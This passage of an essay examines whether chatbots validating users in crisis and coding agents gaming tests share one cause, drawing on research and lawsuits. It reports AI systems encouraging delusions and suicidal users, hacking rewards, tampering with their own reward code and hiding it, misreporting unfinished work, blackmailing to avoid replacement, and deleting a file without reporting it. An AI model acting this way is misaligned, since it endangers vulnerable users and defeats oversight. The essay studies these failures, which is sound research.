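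They averaged this estimate over 512 sycophantic answers, protected the weights that mattered most to ordinary answers, and zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained, about one in ten million. The models then gave in to users less often, even on new questions and with new wording, and kept nearly all their other abilities. But they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, textbooks and tools, although the researchers had used no such examples to choose the weights. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, they found about a third of the same 1,000 weights. When they repeated the original search with different examples of sycophancy, they found 70 to 85 per cent of them, so the two behaviours depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

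These findings concern exam questions with a right answer. Alice Carrier's objection that crisis lines were useless was partly a factual claim, and the family's lawyers say that GPT-4o adopted it without any evidence. Over-weighting would explain this well, but it would not so easily explain a model telling her that it would probably feel as she did. The researchers also found no consistent evidence that giving way on facts shares a mechanism with excessively validating people's judgments and moral views, so their explanation may not apply to emotional validation. Like the earlier finding that agreement and praise are separable, this weakens the case for a single disposition.

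### Copying how people talk

A model could also have learned to agree during pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict human text. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic gave models short messages in which users stated their views. In one, a language researcher called Alice disagreed with a claim about her field. The researchers then asked the models whether they agreed with the claim. Large models overwhelmingly sided with the user, about as strongly before RLHF as after it. The researchers suggested this might be because people who talk to each other online often already share views.

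The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has used this and similar results in a forum discussion to argue that reinforcement learning is not the main source of sycophancy. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team found substantial sycophancy in large models that had only been pretrained, and more after further training on example answers without reinforcement learning. That year, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then increased some forms of sycophancy.

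But pretraining does not always seem to make a model sycophantic. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, nostalgebraist ran one of Anthropic's sycophancy tests on OpenAI's base models, which have only been pretrained. The test has two options, so a model that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time. OpenAI's davinci matched it 53.7 per cent of the time, and an OpenAI researcher found that the base version of GPT-4 did so 56.7 per cent of the time. In an earlier, rougher run, two models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, sided with the user more than 90 per cent of the time. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on only one of them, which suggests that further training can make a model sycophantic with or without it. According to nostalgebraist, the choice of training examples matters more than the method.

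Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, replied that such comparisons have become hard to interpret. Text collected since about late 2023 contains many ChatGPT conversations. If RLHF made ChatGPT agreeable, a newer model can learn to be agreeable from them before its own RLHF. An experimenter would then find that RLHF added little, even though RLHF on an older model caused the agreeableness. Greenblatt also thinks that reinforcement learning caused the GPT-4o episode of April 2025, and that companies have pursued user approval much harder since 2024. He thinks developers could avoid the effect fairly easily if they wanted to.

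Greenblatt's objection does not invalidate the older results. Anthropic's 2022 models predate ChatGPT's conversations, and he accepts that even Claude 2 probably narrowly avoids the problem. Agreement can clearly come from imitation, but imitation and approval can also work together, since pretraining sets the rate of agreement that RLHF then amplifies.

The pretraining argument helps the critics most in comparison with the coding case. In the same discussion, nostalgebraist attributes cheating on programming tests to a newer stage of training that aims narrowly at satisfying verifiers instead of people. If that is right, much of a chatbot's agreeableness comes from human text, while test-gaming comes from training against verifiers. But the evidence on pretraining consists of answers to multiple-choice questions about opinions on politics and language research. It does not show how a base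 model would answer somebody in despair. People online also argue about as readily as they agree.

### Drifting out of character

Chatbot training teaches a base model to play a particular character, a helpful assistant. Perhaps the model slips out of this character in some conversations but not others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure this in three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. They averaged each model's internal state while it played each of up to 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a prophet, and again while it answered as its ordinary self. Subtracting the average of the characters from the ordinary state gave them a direction, the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its default character.

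They then had three stronger models play users in hundreds of conversations of up to 15 turns, on coding, writing, the user's emotional troubles, or the philosophy of AI. The tested models stayed close to the default character throughout the coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened with all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

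In one of these conversations, a simulated user whose family was worried came to believe they were discovering a new kind of mind in Qwen. Qwen at first hedged about whether it was aware, but later wrote, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind and did not recognize the emergency.

To test whether the drift caused such replies, Lu and colleagues stopped the models from drifting. At several layers inside the model, they applied the rule h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0), where h is the internal state, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the state's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the rule leaves a state at 7 unchanged and adds 2 units of v to a state at 3, bringing it up to 5. With the same user messages, the restrained Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion, and the restrained Llama recognised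 the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress. The rule also cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that use role-play to get around a model's safety training, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

The measurements suggest that a model's position depends more on the user's latest message than on gradual drift over the conversation. The content of that message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A practical question can therefore move a model back towards its default character. In one test, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker in illegal trading tips, and it went along with unethical requests. After several ordinary questions about investing, it was back near its default and refused the next harmful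 request about half the time. A user in crisis may ask no such questions, in which case each new message keeps the model away from its default.

Critics can use this to separate the two behaviours. If coding keeps a model in its default character, an agent that writes a fake converter presumably does so in that character, while a chatbot that encourages a user's isolation has left it. But Lu and colleagues did not look at cheating, so agents may also leave the default character when they game a test. The models in the study were smaller than leading chatbots, did no written reasoning, and talked to simulated users.

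Distance from the default also doesn't determine what a model will do. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. So something else must explain why a model that has left its default character affirms the user instead of arguing. Lu and colleagues attribute Qwen's replies to the deluded user to sycophancy, the explanation that drift was supposed to replace.

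A different answer is that the model treats the conversation as fiction. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) read the written reasoning of a recent version of Qwen as it replied to real users with delusions. The model often justified its replies by treating the exchange as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. In one case it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story the user's love had brought it to life. Playing along with a character's beliefs would be right when helping a novelist, but this user was not writing a novel.

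### How ChatGPT changes over twenty turns

In August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, in a post quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. It gave the example of a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI did not say how long this takes or how often it happens. In May 2026, it announced updates to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

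Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tracked how chatbots' behaviour changed turn by turn. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Half were in the ChatGPT app, which few researchers test because somebody has to copy and paste every message. Another model played a trusting user who explored conspiracy theories, signs of mania or odd scientific ideas. It was allowed to follow the chatbot into delusion but told not to lead. Two research assistants marked good and bad behaviour in every reply and rated its strength from 1 to 3.

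| Average strength per reply, in the ChatGPT app | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing a delusion | 3.57 | 1.06 |
| Raising the emotional stakes | 1.73 | 0.28 |
| Flattery and other sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.81 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions and escalated to a similar degree for the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half of the conversations. They suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 started low and peaked near the end, when the user needed it more. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o calmed the user for the first five turns, even recommending professional help, then began to escalate rapidly around the seventh.

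The audit has only 14 conversations for each model in the app, and the two research assistants agreed only moderately about individual behaviours, though the main results held regardless of who did the grading. The conversations, at twenty turns, are also short compared with those in the lawsuits. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, but Kirgis and colleagues do not consider it safe, and it still flattered the user in some way in almost every reply.

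### The loop between user and model

A conversation can escalate without either side intending it, because each responds to the other. Suppose a user mentions a half-formed suspicion and the chatbot calls it perceptive. The user becomes more certain and writes a more confident message. The chatbot then responds to that message, and to its own earlier praise, with stronger validation.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can build up. Suppose the model adds 0.8 units of affirmation for each unit of conviction in the user's message, and each unit of affirmation produces 1.5 units of conviction in the user's next message. Each exchange then multiplies the user's conviction by 1.2 (0.8 × 1.5), so after ten exchanges it is about six times as strong. If the model added only 0.6 units, each exchange would multiply the conviction by 0.9, and after ten it would have fallen to about a third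 of its original strength. The two models would seem fairly similar for the first exchange or two, much as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did in the audit.

A fixed test suite cannot take part in such a loop. Unless the agent tampers with it, the first Roman-numeral test requires an output of 4 for IV, whatever code the agent writes. The error messages change as the agent edits its code, and the agent reacts to them, but the standard for passing stays the same. In a crisis, the user judges the chatbot's replies, and those replies can change the user's standard.

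*AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that adjusting a chatbot's replies to the user's current level of delusional language substantially damped delusional spirals. This suggests that a developer could interrupt a spiral by making the model respond differently as the danger grows, without first removing its tendency to agree.

Still, the loop only amplifies a model's existing tendency to affirm users a little more strongly when they are more convinced. Over-weighting the user's claims, imitation, or training on approval would each produce that tendency. Critics who rely on the loop have explained why a conversation gets worse, but not how the loop starts.

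### Newer models in the same conversations

Defenders of the one-mechanism view can answer that different models behave differently in the same conversation, though they should behave alike if the conversation caused most of the validation. Moore and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o. The researchers gave newer models the same conversations up to each of the user's messages, had them write the next reply, and had another model judge it. They did not feed the new replies back into the conversations, so the loop could not operate and any difference came from the models.

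All the models tested showed less delusion-related behaviour than the original chatbots. The rate was 86 per cent in the original replies and 16 per cent for GPT-5.4. However, Moore and colleagues had picked out the worst stretches of each log, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o itself scored only 50 per cent when rerun. The fairer comparison is therefore between 50 and 16 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

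GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32 per cent, so OpenAI's models got worse before they got better. Larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones, and more written reasoning made little difference. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) simulated conversations with distressed and deluded users and found that models also responded very differently to the same situation. Some smaller open models stepped in when a user was distressed but not when the distress came with a delusion, even though they could recognise it if asked directly.

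These differences show that training strongly affects how a chatbot handles a crisis. They do not show that training on approval caused the problem, because a developer can train a model to resist a pressure whatever its source. To establish the cause, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with approval as a training signal and one without, and compare them in the same long conversations.

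Conversation length also has its own effect. When Moore and colleagues gave a model 350 more of the earlier messages, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm in reply to suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. In a separate analysis that controlled for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, an extra 100 messages still raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 points. Earlier work by Nicholls and colleagues, which *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) builds on, found that accumulated conversation brings out differences between models. This makes short tests a poor guide to which chatbot is safer.

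### Coding agents also get worse over long runs

Long coding tasks go wrong too, which critics who stress the length of crisis conversations have to account for. *SpecBench* (2026) measured coding agents' reward hacking as a gap, in percentage points, that their scores on validation tests don't reveal. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and training them for this kept them aligned for longer. A history of cheating can also matter, as it did in Roth and colleagues' Wordle games.

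Long conversations and large programs are only partly alike. SpecBench measures the size of the program, which is not quite the same as the length of the run, and attributes the larger gaps in larger programs to the growing number of parts that have to work together. A large program gives an agent more places where the tests check too little, which has no equivalent in a long conversation. Nor does a large program involve a user who becomes more convinced with every reply. More capable models also showed smaller gaps in SpecBench, but larger models did not always behave better towards deluded users in Moore and colleagues' tests.

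The forgotten instructions are a closer match. If models follow rules less reliably as the text in front of them grows, that could weaken both a chatbot's adherence to its safety rules and a coding agent's adherence to a programmer's instructions. The two behaviours would then share a cause, but that cause would be a limit on how models handle long texts, which a model could have without ever having learned to win a judge's approval.

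## What happens when the two are studied together?

Few researchers study both crisis validation and test-gaming, and few experiments include both. But some failures have features of each. For example, a coding agent may have its work judged by a person instead of a test suite, and a chatbot may mislead a user about something the user cannot see. These mixed cases help show which differences between the two behaviours matter.

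### Coding work that no program can check

Ryan Greenblatt's idea of apparent-success-seeking comes from his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In the Redwood Research post, he describes giving them large, difficult jobs that a test suite could not fully mark, such as small research projects. He judged the work himself or asked another model to review it.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several jobs at once. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. It did not acknowledge that it hadn't done the conversion until Greenblatt asked. Such reports also misled the models that reviewed them, occasionally even when he had told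 the reviewer which kind of cheating to look for. He saw much more cheating on tasks that were very hard and that no program could grade cleanly.

In this case the coding agent's report misled a person, Greenblatt, who would not have accepted the conversion if he had known that the program was running the old code. Critics' contrast between a coding agent that fools a program and a chatbot that pleases a person therefore does not hold here. The remaining difference is whether the judge can see the fault, and Greenblatt could not see it without reading the code.

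Greenblatt blames the overselling mainly on reinforcement learning with poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. If he is right, coding agents learned to oversell under much the same kind of grading as chatbots, which supports the claim that the two behaviours share a cause in training. But his evidence is one person's experience on unusually hard tasks, and he often cannot tell whether an agent misrepresented its work or misunderstood it. He gives a 70 per cent chance that the problem will shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his, but expects it to persist where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. He is describing conceptual research, but replies to people in crisis also fit that description.

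Greenblatt also considers "AI psychosis", in which a user and a chatbot convince themselves that a worthless discovery is important, much as Allan Brooks did. He thinks it is closely related to overselling and that the two may partly share causes in recent models. But he guesses that much of it, especially with older models such as GPT-4o, comes from the chatbot going along with the user's mood, in something like role-play, and that this is mostly unrelated. GPT-4o is the model in the Carrier and Raine cases, so Greenblatt, who proposed apparent-success-seeking, would probably not use it to explain the conversations that prompted much of this dispute.

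Some coding agents cater to their judge without cheating in the usual sense. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that reason about which tests the evaluation will probably run, write a couple of easy ones, and stop as soon as those pass. They do not hard-code answers or tamper with anything. Such an agent might write a proper converter for Roman numerals only up to a hundred because it guessed that nobody would test larger ones. On office tasks, the same agents guess roughly what the user expects and deliver work that barely meets those expectations. Fu does not count this as reward hacking, because the agent exploits no loophole. It is more like sycophancy because the agent aims at the judge's likely reaction, but the judge still lacks information that would change the verdict.

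### Chatbots trained on a simulated thumbs-up

In November 2024, five months before OpenAI's sycophantic update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a chatbot directly on users' ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated each reply as the user might have. The researchers then trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to more users, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

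| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk with someone drawn to drugs, violence or theft | Support for the wish | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a tool that returns an error | Not hearing about the error | Say that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
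| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the model almost never behaved harmfully, apart from some of its advice on harmful acts and a tendency to agree with users on politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Each therapy conversation contained a single reply, so the chatbot learned to validate users without a long exchange in which the two could escalate.

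The chatbot fools the user in the booking case and pleases the user in the therapy case. A user who cannot see the booking tool's error has no way to know that the chatbot is lying, and would withdraw the thumbs-up on learning that the booking had failed. A user who wants encouragement to take drugs gets it, and the chatbot hides nothing. The same training method and the same kind of rating produced both behaviours, which is good evidence that one training pressure can produce both fooling and pleasing, at least when the judge is a person. It does not show that one behaviour leads to the other, because the ratings rewarded each of them directly. None of the four situations involved code or an automated verifier.

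Williams and colleagues accept that few real people in therapy would reward encouragement to harm themselves or others, so they reran the therapy conversations with a mixture of users. Some had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful support. The rest, whose backgrounds suggested independence, rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes and to advise everyone else properly.

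In this experiment, better detection of vulnerable users would not have helped, because the trained chatbot was already using signs of dependence to choose the harmful reply. This bears on the critics' argument that chatbots fail people in crisis because they do not notice the crisis. The chatbot need not have detected that its replies did harm, only that such users liked them. The signs were also clearer than they would often be in life, because another model had written each background to suggest the trait.

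The trained chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing ordinary safety training into the process reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes left subtler manipulation. A test suite that misses a fake converter has the same weakness, because both checks cover situations in which the system behaves well.

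These results all come from simulated users. The researchers argue that their results matter as long as at least a small share of real users reward harmful answers, which seems a modest assumption after the GPT-4o update. It is much less clear how quickly a large commercial chatbot, trained on many other signals at once, would learn the same behaviour.

### Does learning one behaviour teach the other?

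People who treat crisis conversations as evidence about AI agents assume that a model which learns to please users will also learn to cheat. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested a version of this assumption by training a model in a series of settings that each rewarded a more serious kind of gaming. In the earliest, the model earned reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the part that calculated its reward, without training it on this step.

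The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent, and in seven of those it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials, where the first model's rate would have produced about 137 cases. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers then retrained the model to stop being sycophantic. Tampering fell substantially but stayed above the level of the model that had never gone through the series. This is the most direct evidence for a link between the two behaviours, because changing one changed something close to the other. Training with a general reward for being helpful, honest and harmless made no significant difference to how often the model tampered.

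However, the experimental conditions made a link more likely. Anthropic rewarded dishonest behaviour at every stage, told the model that it was in training, and gave it a private space to plan in. A model that knows it is in training might take the retraining as a sign that its trainers now disapprove of gaming in general, and so cheat less. The sycophancy studied was also political agreement, which is very different from agreeing with someone in despair. Anthropic drew no conclusion about how the models then in public use would behave in realistic settings.

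The Anthropic result that Rogero reports, from November 2025, concerns the opposite direction, in which reward hacking leads to deception and sabotage. The reward hacking took place in coding environments like those the company uses for its products. Deception and sabotage are not measures of sycophancy, so the result does not show whether learning to cheat on code also makes a model more likely to agree with a distressed user.

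One detail of this research may help the critics. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), developers can partly prevent the spread with "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt permits the hack. This narrows the gap between what developers reward and what they say they want. If permission limits the spread, part of what spreads may be the lesson that doing what people have forbidden gets rewarded. A chatbot rewarded for gentle agreement may never treat its agreement as forbidden, and would then learn a narrower lesson. Nobody seems to have tested this for emotional validation.

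Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, also give a fuller account of the o3 experiment that Rogero cites. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, their term for how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

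In a version of o3 from late in its training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finished tasks broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty did so 9 per cent of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed would score well. These versions had no safety training, so OpenAI's released products may behave differently. In a copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward hack, opposite beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 86 points on average, compared with 33 in the ordinary model.

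The method in the forum post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* suggests a way to test, with users in crisis, the view that one mechanism produces both behaviours. Researchers could teach one copy of a chatbot that graders reward agreement with distressed users, teach another that graders penalise it, and compare the replies. If the replies differed greatly, the chatbot would be agreeing at least partly because it expects agreement to score well. If they barely differed, agreement would look more like a habit that no longer depends on how the chatbot expects to be graded. When a reader asked in the comments whether the method could measure sycophancy, a team member replied that it probably could but that they had not explored it.

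The test would improve on the in-context updating study, where telling a model who would see its answer made little difference to its sycophancy. Højmark and colleagues put the belief into training documents instead of the prompt because a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test or not believe it.

They also expect reward-seeking to vary with the setting. A model might rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat, but reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments. If so, the same training would have produced two different habits. Defenders would be right that the behaviours share a cause in training, and critics would be right that they reflect different dispositions.

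### Desperation, calm and agreement

Researchers can also look for a shared tendency by pushing a model's internal state along a direction (steering), as Meek and colleagues did, and checking which behaviours change. If a single tendency produced both behaviours, strengthening it should increase both.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes the nearest thing to such a test. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They fed the stories back into the model, recorded the pattern of activity typical of each emotion, and used these patterns as the directions. Anthropic claims only that the patterns influence what the model does, not that it feels anything.

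The researchers then gave the model coding tasks that it could not complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose after each failed attempt, jumped when the model considered a shortcut that would satisfy only the tests, and subsided once the shortcut passed. Pushing the model towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, and pushing it towards "calm" made it cheat less. The same pushes also raised and lowered the rate of blackmail in a different test, where an early version of the model played an office assistant who could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced.

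Sycophancy seems to respond differently. According to *The geometry of yes*, a forum post about the study, the researchers linked "calm", "happy" and "loving" to sycophantic behaviour, and suppressing such positive directions made the model less sycophantic but harsher. If so, calm reduces test-gaming but increases sycophancy, and test-gaming would then respond to these pushes more like blackmail than like sycophancy.

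Anthropic's examples from ordinary conversations also suggest that the model may be in quite different internal states when it comforts someone and when it cheats on a test. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, the "loving" direction became active before and during the model's sympathetic reply. In a long coding session, the "desperate" direction became active when the model detected that it was running out of room to work.

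This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the same-disposition claim, in which a single internal factor sets the rate of both behaviours. It is weaker evidence against a subtler version, in which one drive produces different behaviours under different conditions. An employee who badly wants approval might flatter the boss on a quiet afternoon and falsify figures when a deadline is near. Calming that employee could easily reduce the falsifying more than the flattery without changing the wish for approval.

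There is also some doubt about what the directions represent. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) points out that the method cannot separate an emotion from the situations that usually accompany it. Stories about desperate people tend to involve failure and a lack of options, so pushing the model towards "desperate" might act like telling it that it has failed and has few options left. Pushing it towards "calm" might act like putting it in a friendly conversation. If so, the experiment mainly shows that different situations bring out different failures, which fits the view that the conversation causes much of the validation.

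An independent researcher ran a similar experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model, and got a different result for cheating. In *Emotion steering moves cheat*, the model plays a coding assistant on its last attempt at an impossible test, under threat of shutdown. It can fake success in various ways. The researcher steered it towards "calm" or a combination of "calm" and "confident", with 50 responses for each condition.

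| Share of responses that cheated, by way of cheating | No push | Towards calm | Towards calm and confident | Away from calm and confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a setting to fake a pass | 26% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Copying a stored answer | 46% | 13% | 8% | 0% |
| Reporting false success to a checking service | 56% | 55% | 43% | Not tested |

Calm alone made almost no difference to the first kind of cheating. Calm combined with confidence increased it but reduced the other two kinds. In the second scenario, pushing in either direction reduced cheating, so a strong push may just disrupt whatever the model was going to do.

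This is weak evidence. Two AI judges agreed only moderately about which responses were cheating (0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researcher trusts only differences of more than about 15 points, and the rise from 26 to 44 per cent is barely larger than that. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written by language models. The experiment did not measure sycophancy, so it cannot show whether calm has opposite effects on the two behaviours in Gemma. It is still a reason not to assume that the effect of calm on cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5 holds for every model and every kind of cheating.

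### Is sycophancy one thing?

The same-disposition claim also assumes that sycophancy is a single tendency. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), whom Ye and colleagues cite, tested this assumption in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They used simple facts and sums such as 18 − 12, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. They compared three behaviours: repeating a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user.

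They found a direction for each behaviour by subtracting averages, as Meek and colleagues did, and compared the directions using the cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In the model's early layers, agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one had a cosine of about 0.99, so the model was processing both as agreement. By the 25th layer the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. The cosine between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout. Steering along any one direction changed that behaviour and left the others almost unchanged.

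The separation of praise and agreement supports the critics, since a developer who fixes one form of sycophancy may not affect the other, let alone test-gaming. But the other result supports the defenders. When the model repeats that 18 − 12 is 5, its reply looks just like honest agreement, yet its internal state differs from the one in which it agrees with a correct sum. The model distinguishes true claims from false ones even while agreeing with a false one, which makes it more like a coding agent that has noticed its solution is a trick. Whether anything similar happens when a chatbot agrees with a despairing person is unknown, because Vennemeyer and colleagues deliberately left out emotional validation, and there is often no correct answer in such cases, as there is for a sum.

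Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive. They told the open model Gemma 2 to play characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict, and put each character through 948 situations involving social pressure. The replies were hard to tell apart, and a program that read only the text identified the motive 57.8 per cent of the time. The model's internal states separated the three motives perfectly from the 14th layer on. The states were still 97 per cent separable when the situation, not an instruction, supplied the motive, which suggests that the instructions alone did not cause the separation.

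Only one of these three motives, winning approval, resembles the mechanism proposed to explain test-gaming. The Carrier logs could fit the others just as well. The model dropped the crisis line when she objected, which looks like avoiding conflict, and told her it would probably feel as she did, which looks like warmth. Knowing which motive applied would require measuring a model's internal state in such a conversation. The motives are also the researchers' labels for patterns in a small set of characters, not established facts about why chatbots agree.

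However, the three motives shared a strong common direction, differed only in weaker ones, and relied on largely the same components of the model. Removing the directions specific to each motive changed the model's behaviour by less than 7 per cent. This suggests a common core of agreement with variations on top, so sycophancy's parts may have a shared source even though they can be separated. The study did not look at cheating, and nobody seems to have checked whether that core is related to test-gaming. Meek and colleagues' hacking direction, which made a model's fictional characters lie more, would be an obvious place to start.

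### Do the models that cheat least also validate least?

If one disposition caused both behaviours, the models that cheat least should also tend to be the safest with people in crisis. The coding half of that comparison is now fairly easy to make. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which ranks 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

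Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than test-gaming, to include both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. That is careless or dishonest, but it does not necessarily involve fooling a test.

No ranking of the same 20 models on crisis validation seems to exist. Older results suggest the two behaviours may be linked. In the 2025 psychosis scenarios, Claude 4 did best and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, and their companies now rank in roughly the same positions on cheating. GPT-5.4, which cheated least in Roth and colleagues' games, also did much better than GPT-4o on the logs of deluded users. But these comparisons mix different generations of models and different tests.

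Even a perfect match between the two rankings would be poor evidence of a common disposition, because companies differ in how much effort they put into safety generally. A company that puts in more effort will probably improve its coding tests, have clinicians review replies to distressed users, and delay a release when the results of either are bad. Its models would then do well on both rankings even if the two faults had unrelated causes inside the model.

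Comparing models from different companies could be misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that a careful company has two models that cheat in 2 and 6 per cent of runs and validate delusions in 12 and 8 per cent of conversations. A careless company's two models cheat in 40 and 60 per cent of runs and validate delusions in 55 and 45 per cent of conversations. Across all four models, more cheating goes with more validation, but within each company the model that cheats more validates less. Ranking the four together would suggest that a common tendency produces both behaviours, when the pattern only reflects how careful each company was.

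Every leading model that Britain's AI Security Institute examined tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute attributes much of the variation in cheating to training techniques, including alignment training, and not only to how capable a model is. It adds that some models described their cheating as permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. A ranking that counts such cases therefore partly measures how well models understand instructions.

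A model's position on either ranking may also change considerably when the test includes the situations in which it fails. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 frequently misleading on work that was hard to check, although Anthropic's own reports had led him to expect well-behaved models. Williams and colleagues' chatbots could pass standard sycophancy tests while encouraging harmful wishes in 2 per cent of users.

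Comparing models from the same company removes part of the problem. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But models from one company also differ in many other ways, and the company may improve both behaviours at once between generations.

A more informative experiment would change one behaviour and measure the other, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it retrained its model against sycophancy. A developer could make a current model's coding tests much harder to exploit, leave the chat training alone, and then run the model through simulated crises. The developer could also retrain the model's replies to distressed users and then give it impossible coding tasks. The companies that make these models already have both kinds of test, but none seems to have published such an experiment.
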